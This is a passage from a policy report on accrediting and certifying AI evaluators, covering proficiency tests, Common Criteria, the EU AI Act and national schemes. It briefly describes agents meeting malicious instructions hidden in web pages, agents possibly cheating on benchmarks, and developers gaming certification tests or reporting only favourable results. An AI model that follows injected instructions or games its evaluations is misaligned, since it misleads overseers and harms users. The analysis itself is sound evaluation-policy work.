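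The judges disagreed with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An evaluator that checked its automated grader only in English could therefore report a precise but badly wrong score for Kiswahili. Human grades are also an imperfect reference. Seah and colleagues describe annotators who disagreed about the same transcript, and tasks with no obvious answer, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

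### Evaluators can agree and still be wrong

Proficiency tests work best when laboratories make different mistakes. If every evaluator uses the same faulty task, they may all get the same wrong result and still have excellent En scores.

The hacking tests contained several such faults. One Intercode prompt referred agents to "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test computer couldn't reach, so both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of test-environment faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. More capable agents might have worked around many of these faults, but the measured success rates were probably too low.

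An automated scan of the transcripts also found failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the 40 or so hardest Intercode tasks, but in few of the easy ones. Those tasks may have been hard partly because the test computers had no internet access, or agents may be more likely to look for help online when they are stuck. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so the evaluator has to check that each task can be solved in the environment it provides.

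Benchmarks can also measure the wrong thing even when the software works. In some tests, an agent received a harmless request but found a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or file. Both models seemed to resist these attacks better in Farsi than in English. Canada's evaluators concluded that this was because the agents were worse at following instructions and using tools in Farsi. They expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as the agents get better at the language. Even if ten laboratories reproduced the Farsi score exactly, it would not be evidence of good safeguards.

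Translation can cause similar confusion. AfroBench, a benchmark that covers 64 African languages, adapts many of its tasks from English, so, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out, a low score may reflect a poor fit between the task and the language rather than a weakness in the model. The Network's guide adds that automated grading can push evaluators towards testing skills that are easy for a machine to mark. It advises them to compare each benchmark with other tests of the same skill. Accreditation bodies would need technical experts to examine these comparisons, because a proficiency test with a single set of tasks can't show whether those tasks measure the right thing.

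### What a proficiency scheme would need

A downloadable model could serve as the test item, as well as a reference material, because every participant can confirm that it has an identical copy. Participants would still run their copies on different hardware and software, which could degrade the model's performance, but part of the scheme's purpose is to find out who has set up the model badly.

Secret tasks are harder to arrange. The multilingual exercise published its prompts, which helps other researchers but would let participants practise on them. An organiser would have to write new tasks for each round, or keep a large private stock and release a few at a time. If participants ran a downloadable model on their own computers, they would at least not have to show the tasks to its developer.

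Setting the assigned value is probably the biggest difficulty. ISO's draft allows an organiser to take it from experts, from the participants' results, or from how it made the item. For an evaluation of leaks, the organiser could use the last method by building a banking assistant that gives away a dummy record in 3% of conversations of a specified kind, then checking which evaluators report about 3%. Nobody knows how to build a model with exactly 44% of the skill needed for a set of hacking tasks, so there the organiser would have to rely on expert teams or the participants' results.

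Relying on participants is risky in such a small field. Take the pilot's three SQuAD2.0 scores, use their mean as X and their standard deviation as σ, and the z scores are about −1, 0 and 1. Everyone passes, although the results are up to 9.4 points apart. In fact, if the organiser calculates X and σ from n participants in this simple way, no z score can exceed

(n − 1) / √n

With ten participants, the number of members in the Network, the maximum score is 2.85, so no participant could get an unacceptable score. That would require at least eleven participants. Statistical methods that give less weight to extreme results would help, as would a σ based on the accuracy that users need.

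Even a sound consensus may be the wrong target when evaluators want to know the most a model can do. If the assigned value is 0.44 and σ is 0.05, an evaluator that reports 0.55 gets a z score of 2.2, which is classed as questionable. Its agent may have cheated, or the evaluator may have written better prompts than everyone else, in which case its result is the most informative one. The organiser would have to read the transcripts and, if the successes were genuine, raise the assigned value.

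It would therefore make sense to run two kinds of round. In one, every participant would use the same prompts, settings and token budget, so any large difference in scores would point to a fault in someone's software or setup. In the other, participants would get the same working time and try to get the best performance they could from the model. Prescribed prompts make scores easier to compare, but they don't test whether an evaluator can find a dangerous ability that takes effort to bring out.

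Much of the practical groundwork exists. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are free programs for running evaluations and recording the results. The Network's guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, the American standards institute's guidance on automated evaluations. The institute's AI centre also wrote the version of Cybench that the Network used in 2025. But the Network's guide doesn't cover red-teaming, interpreting results or writing new tests, and it leaves the special problems of testing agents to other documents. Guidance also can't show whether a particular evaluator follows it well.

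The Network could organise a scheme itself. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Britain became the Network's coordinator when the Network changed its name. However, its members would be organising a test of their own work. A national metrology institute may be a better choice, because it has experience of setting reference values for other laboratories. Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which has a centre for AI measurement, would be one natural candidate.

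An organiser could start with grading, which needs no new model or secret hacking tasks. It would send the same few hundred transcripts to every evaluator and compare their verdicts. ISO's draft gives the example of requiring at least 80% of participants to agree before their shared answer counts as correct. Under such a rule, the organiser would drop cases like the message to the doctor, or first write a clearer definition of safe behaviour. Dropping too many cases would make the test easier than real work. The organiser would also need fluent speakers of each language. Kenya's institute has already graded Kiswahili transcripts in two exercises, so it could help set the reference verdicts for that language, in which the automated judges did especially badly.

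## Should AI models or systems be certified as products, with laboratories underneath?

Someone has to decide whether a model's score is good enough, even if every evaluator gets the same score. In product certification, a certification body accredited to ISO/IEC 17065 makes that decision, and it can rely on an accredited laboratory for the tests.

The IT security industry has certified products in roughly this way since the 1990s. Those products have bugs, updates and attackers, so they are a closer precedent for AI than a kettle is. The industry's record suggests that the design could work for an AI system with a narrow job, such as an assistant that answers bank customers' questions, though it suits a general-purpose model much less well.

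### How Common Criteria certification divides the work

The Common Criteria are an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for stating and evaluating the security of IT products. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the process from the point of view of an evaluator at an accredited American laboratory. More than thirty countries recognise Common Criteria certificates, and the United States requires them for products in its national security systems.

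The vendor first writes a security target, a document that lists its security claims for the product and defines which parts the laboratory will examine. The claims can follow a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a product category such as firewalls. The laboratory sets up the product using the vendor's instructions, tests each claim and looks for vulnerabilities. For example, if the vendor claims that a router supports twelve encryption options, the evaluator connects to it to check and may find only nine. The laboratory reports to the certification body or national scheme, which reviews the work before anyone issues a certificate.

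The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the EU's own version, known as EUCC. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, produced the first candidate scheme in 2020, and certification bodies have been able to issue certificates since February 2025, according to the agency's *EUCC*. Vendors can't assess themselves, and they must hand over all the evidence the evaluation needs, including source code where necessary. The laboratory and the certification body both need accreditation. For certificates at the "high" level, where attackers are likely to be more capable, they also need authorisation from a national authority.

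TrustCB, for instance, is accredited to ISO/IEC 17065 for EUCC by the Dutch accreditation body, RvA. The laboratory and the certification body can also belong to the same company, as DEKRA's *EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme on Common Criteria (EUCC)* shows. ISO/IEC 17065 still bars evaluators from taking part in the certification decision, but the evaluators and the people who make that decision then work for the same firm, which has an interest in the vendor's repeat business.

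### How long it takes and what it costs

*Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) puts the average certification at about $250,000 and six months to a year. The cost includes the laboratory's and certification body's fees, the vendor's own work and any outside help. Individual figures vary a lot. University of Texas at Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of older lecture slides, gives $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years for level 4 on a seven-level scale of assurance. CCLab's *Common Criteria EAL4+ evaluation within 4 months*, an advertisement from a laboratory, offers evaluation at a similar level within four months.

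If the maker of the bank assistant released a new version every month and paid $250,000 for a full evaluation of each, it would spend $3 million a year, which a large developer could afford. The delay is a bigger problem. If each evaluation took six months, then by the time a version was certified, six newer ones would have been released.

One way to control the delay is to fix the evaluation time in advance. *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products*, a European standard, sets out evaluations that use a predefined amount of time and work. An AI scheme could do the same, as long as the certificate stated the limit. Ten days of attacks on an assistant may find much less than two months would, and a buyer can't tell from the word "certified" how long the laboratory tested.

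### What happens when the product is patched

A certificate normally covers one version in one configuration. Under EUCC, it lasts at most five years unless the national authority approves a longer period, and the vendor must promise that the products it sells under the certificate are "strictly identical" to the one evaluated. Software needs updates to stay secure, so the scheme has rules for changes. In December 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* tightened them by defining a major change as one that may adversely affect the assurance in the certificate, and all other changes as minor.

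The vendor can also have the laboratory assess its patching process during the original certification. The vendor can then use quicker routes for some patches, but it must report or submit each patch within five working days. The right-hand column lists possible equivalents for the bank assistant.

| Change | What EUCC requires | Possible equivalent for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Minor change | The certification body checks the vendor's analysis and adds a maintenance report; the certificate stays the same | A corrected user manual |
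| Major change | The laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing earlier results that still apply | A new underlying model |
| Patch outside the evaluated boundary | The vendor reports it; the certificate stays the same | A new layout for the bank's web page |
| Patch for a minor change agreed in advance | The laboratory reviews it and the certification body updates the certificate as needed | An addition to a list of blocked phrases |
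| Patch for a critical vulnerability | The laboratory re-evaluates it, but the vendor can release it meanwhile | A fix for a trick that already exposes customers' data |

The last route matters because the Commission's examples of major changes include fixing an exploitable vulnerability. Without that route, a vendor might have to choose between protecting its customers and keeping its certificate. The Commission also warns that a series of minor changes can add up to a major one, which is useful guidance for a product that changes a little every week.

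EUCC also covers changes outside the product. If attackers develop new methods, the laboratory can repeat the vulnerability assessment on an unchanged product. If the product no longer passes, the certification body should withdraw the certificate. An AI scheme would need the same power, since somebody may discover a new way to trick the assistant soon after it passes.

### What the certificates have missed

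Patel recounts that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in products certified at high levels. In one case they defeated a certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. Patel doesn't estimate how often such failures happen, and uncertified products may well be worse. But economists have long blamed a conflict of interest, since the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Adding a certification body doesn't remove that conflict, though it means someone else reads the laboratory's report.

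The boundary also causes trouble because a vendor can declare that another system will handle passwords, and the laboratory then assumes this instead of testing it. The assistant's maker could similarly declare that each bank will filter its customers' messages. The certificate would then give no assurance about what happens at a bank that doesn't. EUCC lets applicants write their own security targets, although they can also follow a certified protection profile. The American scheme requires a product to match its protection profile exactly, so a vendor can't drop an awkward requirement.

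Some evidence is also hard to collect. If an evaluator enters a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the device closed the connection but not why. AI evaluators face a harder version of this problem, because a transcript doesn't show whether the assistant refused a request in order to protect private data or only because it had seen that request in training. The laboratory would have to vary the wording and the situation to find out.

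### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already provides for something close to product certification, in which notified bodies assess certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. A notified body is an assessor that a member state has designated under EU product law and reported to the Commission.

Most providers of high-risk systems won't need a notified body. For uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, they check their own systems. Providers of biometric systems may do so too if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has formally recognised for the purpose. Otherwise they need a notified body. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through the assessment that the law on that product requires. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) criticise the reliance on self-assessment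 and contrast it with the yearly independent audits that another EU law requires of very large online platforms.

Where a notified body is involved, it has strong powers, including a level of access that few external evaluators of AI models can count on. CEN-CENELEC's technical report on AI conformity assessment quotes these powers from a nearly final text of the Act. The notified body examines the technical documentation and can get full access to the training and test data when its work requires it. It can demand more tests, and must carry out its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can also examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only after other reasonable methods have failed.

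The Act doesn't require notified bodies to follow one particular ISO standard. A candidate can show its competence to the national authority with an accreditation certificate or other evidence. CEN-CENELEC prefers ISO/IEC 17065, but the procedure for biometric systems resembles module H1 in EU product law, in which the notified body assesses the provider's quality system and examines the product's design. Laboratory testing is not the main part of the biometric procedure.

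The technical report's reason comes from medical devices. Nobody can test software exhaustively, so assessors of medical software came to rely on how the manufacturer develops it and monitors it after sale. This is a good argument against relying only on a laboratory, but the PIP breast implants showed the danger of relying only on documents and quality systems. The AI Act lets a notified body run its own tests but requires them only when the body is dissatisfied with the provider's, so a body that trusts a provider too easily may never test anything.

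### The first accreditations for biometric systems

On 10 March 2026, DEKRA (2026) announced that RvA had accredited it to assess three kinds of biometric AI system under the Act: those that identify people at a distance, those that infer emotions from biometric data, and those that sort people by physical or behavioural traits. DEKRA described itself both as the first certification body to gain this accreditation and as the first accredited "laboratory". Because it used both terms and named no ISO standard, a buyer would have to look up the scope of the accreditation to find out what RvA had assessed.

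BSI (2026) followed two weeks later with a "temporary accreditation" from RvA for the same three kinds of system. BSI describes its assessment as an evaluation of technical documentation, quality management and supporting evidence, which fits module H1. It offers tests of algorithms and datasets as a separate service. Accreditation alone doesn't make either company a notified body, because a member state must still designate it.

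DEKRA's announcement gives August 2026 as the deadline for high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission had proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for biometric and other stand-alone systems, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers should therefore check the deadline in the current text of the Act rather than rely on a certifier's press release.

### Which parts of an AI scheme are missing?

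CEN-CENELEC's technical report covers how AI standards relate to management system certification, inspection, testing, verification and product certification. CEN-CENELEC also sorts the rules into five levels, which makes it easier to see what an AI product scheme lacks.

| Level | What the rules cover | Examples | Ready for AI products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accreditation bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 | Yes |
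| 2 | The activities a body can seek accreditation for | Testing, inspection, certification | Yes, in general terms |
| 3 | Bodies that certify or verify | ISO/IEC 17065, 17021-1 and 17029 | Yes |
| 4 | How such bodies must work in a particular field | ISO/IEC 42006, for auditors of AI management systems | Mostly missing |
| 5 | The product or organisation itself | ISO 9001; the AI Act | Few precise limits |

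The first three levels could already support an AI scheme. At level 4, ISO/IEC 42007, still a draft in July 2026, would help scheme owners decide what to test, how often and who should do it, but a certifier couldn't apply it as a scheme by itself. At level 5, CEN-CENELEC lists EN 18286, a quality management standard written for the AI Act, as a draft. The finished standard will describe how a provider should manage its work, but it won't set a limit on how many leaks an assistant may have.

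Writing precise requirements for AI products is probably the slowest part of certifying them. Common Criteria users have had the same difficulty with new technology. Sun, Li and colleagues surveyed organisations in Australia and elsewhere for *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022). About 46% of those who answered a question about missing protection profiles agreed that the gap made certification difficult. One respondent complained that no Common Criteria method existed for products whose security functions run partly in the cloud, where most AI assistants also run.

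### Inspection, and NVIDIA's own laboratory

Inspection under ISO/IEC 17020 suits assessments that rely more on expert judgement than on measurement. In June 2025, ANAB listed forklifts, humanoid robots and autonomous surgery among the applications for NVIDIA's accredited Halos lab. The inspectors apply established safety standards, such as IEC 61508 for the electronic systems that keep machines safe, and don't measure what a language model can do.

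The lab examines how partner companies combine their technology with NVIDIA's own Halos system. An NVIDIA vice-president called this "rigorous, independent evaluation", but inspection bodies differ in how independent they are. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, then in force, divided them into three types. Type A is independent of the companies that design, make, supply or use the things it inspects. Type B inspects only for its own parent organisation. Type C can belong to a company that designs, makes, supplies or uses such things, and can also inspect for outsiders.

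ANAB's announcement doesn't state the lab's type. Type C seems to fit best, because NVIDIA supplies part of what the lab inspects and the partners are separate companies. Such a lab can be very competent, since few people know Halos better than NVIDIA's engineers. But NVIDIA also gains when more partners build on its system, so a buyer who wants an inspector with no stake in the result should ask for type A.

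### Verifying a developer's claims

A developer might instead ask a third party to confirm one specific claim. CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment* lists ISO/IEC 17029 as the standard for bodies that do this. Greenhouse gas reporting already works this way.

The assistant's maker could claim that it ran 1,000 leak tests on version 3.1 before release, recorded four leaks and left nothing out. A verifier would compare the claim with the test logs, the release date and the version of the model. It might find that the company had run 3,000 tests and reported the best 1,000. Verification suits the safety promises that developers publish, because the verifier doesn't need a pass mark to establish whether a company did what it said it did.

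However, the developer chooses which claim to have verified. It could ask for verification of its leak tests and make no claim about fraud. If the test prompts were too easy, the claim would still be true, just as an accurate account of weak tests satisfied much of ISO/IEC 42001. A regulator or large customer could help by specifying which claims a developer must make.

### AIUC-1 and quarterly tests

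AIUC-1 is a private certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also works on insurance for such agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AIUC and AICPA, the American accountants' institute. It pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on how a company's controls protect its customers' data. AIUC-1 adds quarterly technical tests of the agent itself.

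Pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1 covers both the company and its product, as ISO/IEC 42001 and a product certificate together would. The basis is different, however, because accountants perform SOC 2 examinations under their own profession's rules. A buyer should still ask who certifies to AIUC-1 and what accreditation they hold. Desai has a commercial interest in the subject as head of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance.

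Quarterly tests are a clear improvement on a yearly audit, but they would still miss two out of three versions of an agent that changed every month. Insurance might give the certifier a better incentive than a fee does. A company that certifies and insures an agent will lose money if its certification is too lenient, provided that customers' losses lead to claims. Harm to people who can't make a claim wouldn't give the company the same incentive to be strict.

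### Can anyone certify a general-purpose model?

Because the bank assistant has one main job, a scheme could list what it must and must not do. A general-purpose model may write a wedding speech for one user and attack code for another, so no list of requirements could cover every use. A certificate that simply called the model safe would go beyond what any laboratory had tested. The AI Act leaves such models to the Commission's AI Office, which has its own criteria for external evaluators, rather than to notified bodies.

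Supporters of certification can answer that chips and operating systems have many uses too. Common Criteria certificates cover them by listing security functions and the conditions in which they should work. A certifier could likewise state that a named version of a model, with its safeguards on, resisted a specified set of attempts to obtain instructions for making a nerve agent. That finding would be useful even if the certifier couldn't predict everything else people might do with the model.

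The same approach could help companies that build on someone else's model. Common Criteria schemes certify composite products, such as a payment card that uses an already certified chip, and EUCC requires the laboratory that tested the chip to share relevant information with the one testing the card. According to *Chain of trust* (2024), German and Dutch certification bodies also require a fresh evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months. An AI model is a less dependable component than a chip because new instructions, tools or further training can change its behaviour. A certifier would therefore have to repeat many of the model's tests on the finished product, and an 18-month interval between evaluations would be far too long.

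Updates complicate certification more for models than for ordinary software. An engineer who changes ten lines of a program can often work out which functions the change affects, but a small amount of extra training may alter a model's answers on unrelated subjects. EUCC's distinction between minor and major changes would be difficult to apply in advance, since even the developer may not know which kind it has made. The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, but it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment, at least for systems that go on learning after sale.

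A scheme could instead let the results decide. Every new version would go through the same automated tests, and the certifier would call in people only if a score moved by more than an agreed amount. This might take hours instead of months, but frequent retesting creates a statistical trap. Recall the certificate that allows ten leaks in 1,000 attempts. If a version's true leak rate is 1.5%, and the attempts are independent, it still has about a 12% chance of passing. A developer that submitted six versions this bad would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one certified:

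1 − 0.88⁶ ≈ 54%

The certifier could lower the limit to four leaks. Version 3.1 of the assistant, which leaked four times, would barely pass, while a version with a true rate of 1.5% would pass less than once in a thousand tries. The certifier should also count failed submissions and change some of the prompts each time, or developers could practise on its tests.

The biggest obstacle is choosing the limit. For the bank assistant, banks and their regulators have some idea of what a leak costs and could write the equivalent of a protection profile. Nobody has a comparable basis for deciding how many software flaws a general-purpose model may find before it becomes too dangerous to release. That limit depends on who can use the model, how quickly defenders can fix the flaws, and what attackers can already do without it.

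A scheme could avoid an absolute limit by requiring a new model to be no more dangerous than the last certified one. That would be easier to agree on, but it would treat the old model as acceptable without showing that it was. It could also block a model that is better at finding flaws for defenders to fix. Certifiers could start with narrow properties for which customers or regulators can justify a numerical pass mark, and leave the rest to test reports that give results without a verdict. Gujarat's factories paid their auditors, but those auditors did not set the pollution limits. A certifier that declared a whole model safe today would be paid by the developer and would also have to invent the pass mark.

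## How do governments now decide who may evaluate or audit AI developers?

Few governments let accreditation bodies choose AI evaluators. The EU plans to score evaluators, California will designate them, and Britain wants to certify individual professionals first. Singapore has designed an accreditation programme for firms that test AI, but a foundation linked to the government runs it, not the national accreditation body.

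Accreditation covers an applicant's competence, impartiality, methods and continuing performance. Most of the new schemes cover competence and many cover impartiality, but they are vaguer about methods and continuing performance. Some don't specify whether the applicant would test a model or audit the company that built it.

### The EU's scores for external evaluators

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm across society. One duty is to evaluate these models, and a code of practice describes how developers can hire external evaluators to do so. The Commission's AI Office must then judge whether the developer has complied, so it needs to decide which evaluators to believe.

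In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss what external evaluators of general-purpose AI models should have to show. The AI Office presented a proposal to 19 organisations on 15 July and published a report on the discussion on 21 October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office wants to develop a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence, and to make at least parts of it public. Evaluators should know the field they are testing, have the skills to assess systemic risks, and be free from managerial, financial or operational influence by the developer. The participants mostly liked the proposal but wanted clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Office describes the report as its current views,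 which may change.

ISO/IEC 17025 is the closest standard because the work is testing, but the AI Office seems to want more independence than the standard requires. A developer's own laboratory can be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, even though it could hardly be free of the developer's managerial influence. The two published criteria also describe only the evaluator, not its methods or later performance.

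An evaluator either has accreditation for a given test or lacks it, whereas an average score can let strength on one criterion offset weakness on another. Suppose the Office marked skill and independence out of ten and averaged them. A highly skilled evaluator that depended on the developer for most of its income might get 9 for skill and 3 for independence, the same average as a fairly skilled and fairly independent one with 6 for each. The Office could avoid this by setting a minimum mark for each criterion.

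Track record is another difficulty. The Office sensibly chose the workshop's participants partly for their experience of evaluating general-purpose models, but if the scores reward the same experience, new evaluators will struggle to get started. Much of the best experience also comes from confidential work. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a further workshop, dated 27 November 2026, asks how to take account of work done under confidentiality agreements.

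The scores would cover only evaluators that developers engage. The Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but the July workshop did not discuss requirements for those experts. Notified bodies are subject to separate rules.

### Singapore's accreditation for AI testers

Singapore's scheme is for businesses that want an outside firm to attack their AI products to find weaknesses before launch. The Singapore Economic Development Board (2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced it on 18 May 2026. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's media and communications authority, will run it. The foundation's reason for the scheme was that customers had trouble finding a qualified AI testing firm because nobody had clearly defined one.

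The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria for accreditation. The foundation will check the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the authority's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It will also look at the firm's finances, track record and capacity, and at whether it can do everything it advertises. Firms must also commit to doing business in Singapore, which has more to do with industrial policy than with competence.

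ISO/IEC 17025 is again the closest accreditation standard, since the foundation examines technical competence for a documented scope. But the published criteria don't mention impartiality, so a firm could apparently find faults in a client's chatbot and then sell the client the repairs without breaking any of them. The foundation also offers accredited firms introductions to potential customers, a practice that a national accreditation body would be expected to justify. This may help a young industry, but it means the foundation promotes the same firms it has to judge.

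The foundation acknowledges that accreditation shows a firm can assess a defined set of risks but does not guarantee that any AI system is safe. It also acknowledges that each assessment describes the system on the day of testing and leaves out later updates, risks that emerge in use, differences between deployments, and problems that arise when the system connects to someone else's software. A bank whose assistant passed would still have to decide for itself whether it was safe to connect the assistant to another company's payment system.

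Applicants will pay no fees for accreditation. It will last 12 months, while ISO/IEC 17011 allows up to five years for a full cycle. Yearly renewal lets the foundation update its criteria as testing changes, but the published outline doesn't mention proficiency tests or visits between renewals.

The foundation expected to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026. At the end of August it was still consulting the industry on what to assess and inviting firms to express interest. It is unclear whether the programme opened on time.

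### Britain starts with individuals

The UK government considered accrediting AI assurance firms and decided it was too early. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, but says the quality of what they sell is unclear. The roadmap compares three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms.

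The government objected to certifying processes, such as a method for finding bias in a recruitment tool. It argued that certification would be slow and expensive, would be awkward for firms that combine methods differently for each client, and would make methods harder to update. It also argued that certification might give the impression that experts agree on a method when they don't.

It argued against accreditation on the grounds that assurance firms offer too many different services for one set of requirements, and that few suitable standards exist. The second reason is stronger. An accreditation body doesn't need one set of technical requirements for everything AI assurance firms do, because each firm would have its own scope. But it does need some way to tell whether each test is any good, and in 2025 it would have had little basis for judging that.

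The roadmap suggests that the most feasible form of accreditation in the short term might be accredited certification of assurance firms' own management systems. That would show customers that a firm was well organised, but not that its tests worked.

The government therefore chose to begin with the people who do assurance work. It planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information assurers need from clients. A certification or registration scheme could follow, perhaps starting with AI auditors, whose work is relatively mature. The government also set aside £11 million to develop new assurance methods.

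Research done with the Alan Turing Institute for the roadmap found that governance auditors need more leadership and strategic skills, while people who assess the technology need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. A scheme based on this finding would separate company audits from model tests more clearly than many of the American laws do.

The nearest accreditation standard is ISO/IEC 17024, which covers bodies that certify people. None of the AI assurance qualifications available in 2025 came from a UKAS-accredited body.

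Certifying individuals first makes some sense because methods in this field go out of date quickly and a good evaluator can learn new ones. But a personal certificate gives no assurance about the employer's computers, methods or willingness to report unfavourable results. Gujarat's auditors also had relevant degrees, and many still reported false readings.

### California's designated verifiers

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a category of "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. This deadline applies only to the rules, so the first designations could come later. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a press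 report on the bill, instead treats 2028 as the deadline for certifying the organisations themselves.

An applicant must show that it is qualified and list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider the technical expertise of the applicant's staff, how the applicant manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from control by the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay it reasonable market rates if payment doesn't depend on the result. An IVO can lose its designation for reasons including misrepresentation, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

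After designation, an IVO must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance and funding. The law doesn't require the agency to watch the IVO at work, repeat any of its tests or compare its results with anyone else's. An accreditation body would at least watch the IVO at work.

The law is unclear about whether IVOs are meant to work as management-system auditors or as testing laboratories. It defines an IVO as a kind of "AI auditor", and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. A covered audit assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law, which sounds like management-system auditing. But the agency designates IVOs for their expertise in assessing a model's risks and choosing the metrics, which seems closer to what a testing laboratory does.

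The evaluator that gives models 200 software-flaw tasks has the expertise the law describes, but it never examines a company's controls, so it may not count as an AI auditor and may therefore be unable to become an IVO. An audit firm that interviews staff and samples records clearly conducts covered audits, but it may know too little about measuring a model's abilities. Under another clause, the law doesn't require an IVO to audit legal compliance in order to register, which helps the evaluator but is hard to reconcile with the definition. The agency might also treat a model's safeguards as "systems" and accept tests of them as audits. It will have to settle these questions in its criteria.

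The bill's history helps to explain the confusion. The original version was close to product certification. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have let private bodies certify AI models and applications and later withdraw the certificates. In a lawsuit over injury or damage, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side showed otherwise. A later draft, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, defined a covered audit as either checking whether an AI system or model obeyed state law or assessing it against an "advanced safety standard". The final law replaced both with an audit of controls but kept the language about expertise in model risks.

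It also dropped the legal presumption. A court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence, and no developer has to hire an IVO. Companies therefore have less reason to buy an audit, but a lenient IVO also does less harm to the public.

The companion law, AB 1405, works more like a licence. It requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct covered audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Auditors will pay annual fees, and the public will be able to report misconduct, according to CalMatters. The rule applies to audits of controls, so a firm that only measures what models can do may not need to register.

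OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, opposed them because California would be creating its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this objection. It requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to let companies reuse similar audits. The law names no ISO/IEC standard, so the agency could accept accreditation as evidence of competence or devise its own test.

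### Other American laws and bills

Kalkar and colleagues reviewed American legislation on independent verification up to October 2026. The last column of the table below gives the accreditation standard that seems closest to each scheme, though no scheme is known to require the standard listed for it.

| Law or bill | Stage | What it provides for | Who approves the assessor | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
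| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | Voluntary assessments of AI systems against the state's risk standards | Department of Consumer Protection, which may approve up to five in a pilot | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Compulsory yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | No authority named | ISO/IEC 17021-1 or 17025, depending on what "audit" means |
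| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in April 2026 | A study of whether IVOs would be useful | Nobody yet | None |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | Voluntary licences for IVOs, which choose the risks they assess | Attorney General | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits of frontier models every six months | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body | ISO/IEC 17025 or 17020 |
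| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Compulsory assessments of very large frontier developers every six months | Department of Commerce | ISO/IEC 17025 or 17020 |

(Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models.)

Connecticut's pilot is the clearest about what is assessed, because an approved body checks an AI system against requirements the state has set. A company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case, which gives companies a reason to look for the most lenient of the five bodies.

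Illinois requires audits for "catastrophic risk assessments", which could mean either of two jobs. The auditor might assess the risks itself, which would normally involve testing the model. Or it might check that the developer had made its own assessment properly, which it could do largely from documents and interviews. Kalkar and colleagues classify the law as aimed at models, but a developer might prefer the second reading because that kind of audit is cheaper and requires less access.

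Auditors in Illinois must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but no agency is responsible for deciding who qualifies. If the developer pays for the audit, an auditor can presumably accept that fee and still count as financially independent. A developer could hire an accredited firm to show that it had chosen carefully, but it would still have to find one whose accreditation covers this kind of audit.

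The two federal proposals give the government a stronger role. The FRONTIER AI Act would have assessors verify that developers are reducing catastrophic risks, which could require both tests and an audit of the developers' practices. It would also have CAISI develop evaluation frameworks and standards that the assessors could use. The Great American AI Act would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Without some protection, most firms might refuse to assess risks that could lead to enormous claims. But the draft would also protect careless assessors from negligence suits like those that women who received PIP implants could bring against TÜV Rheinland.

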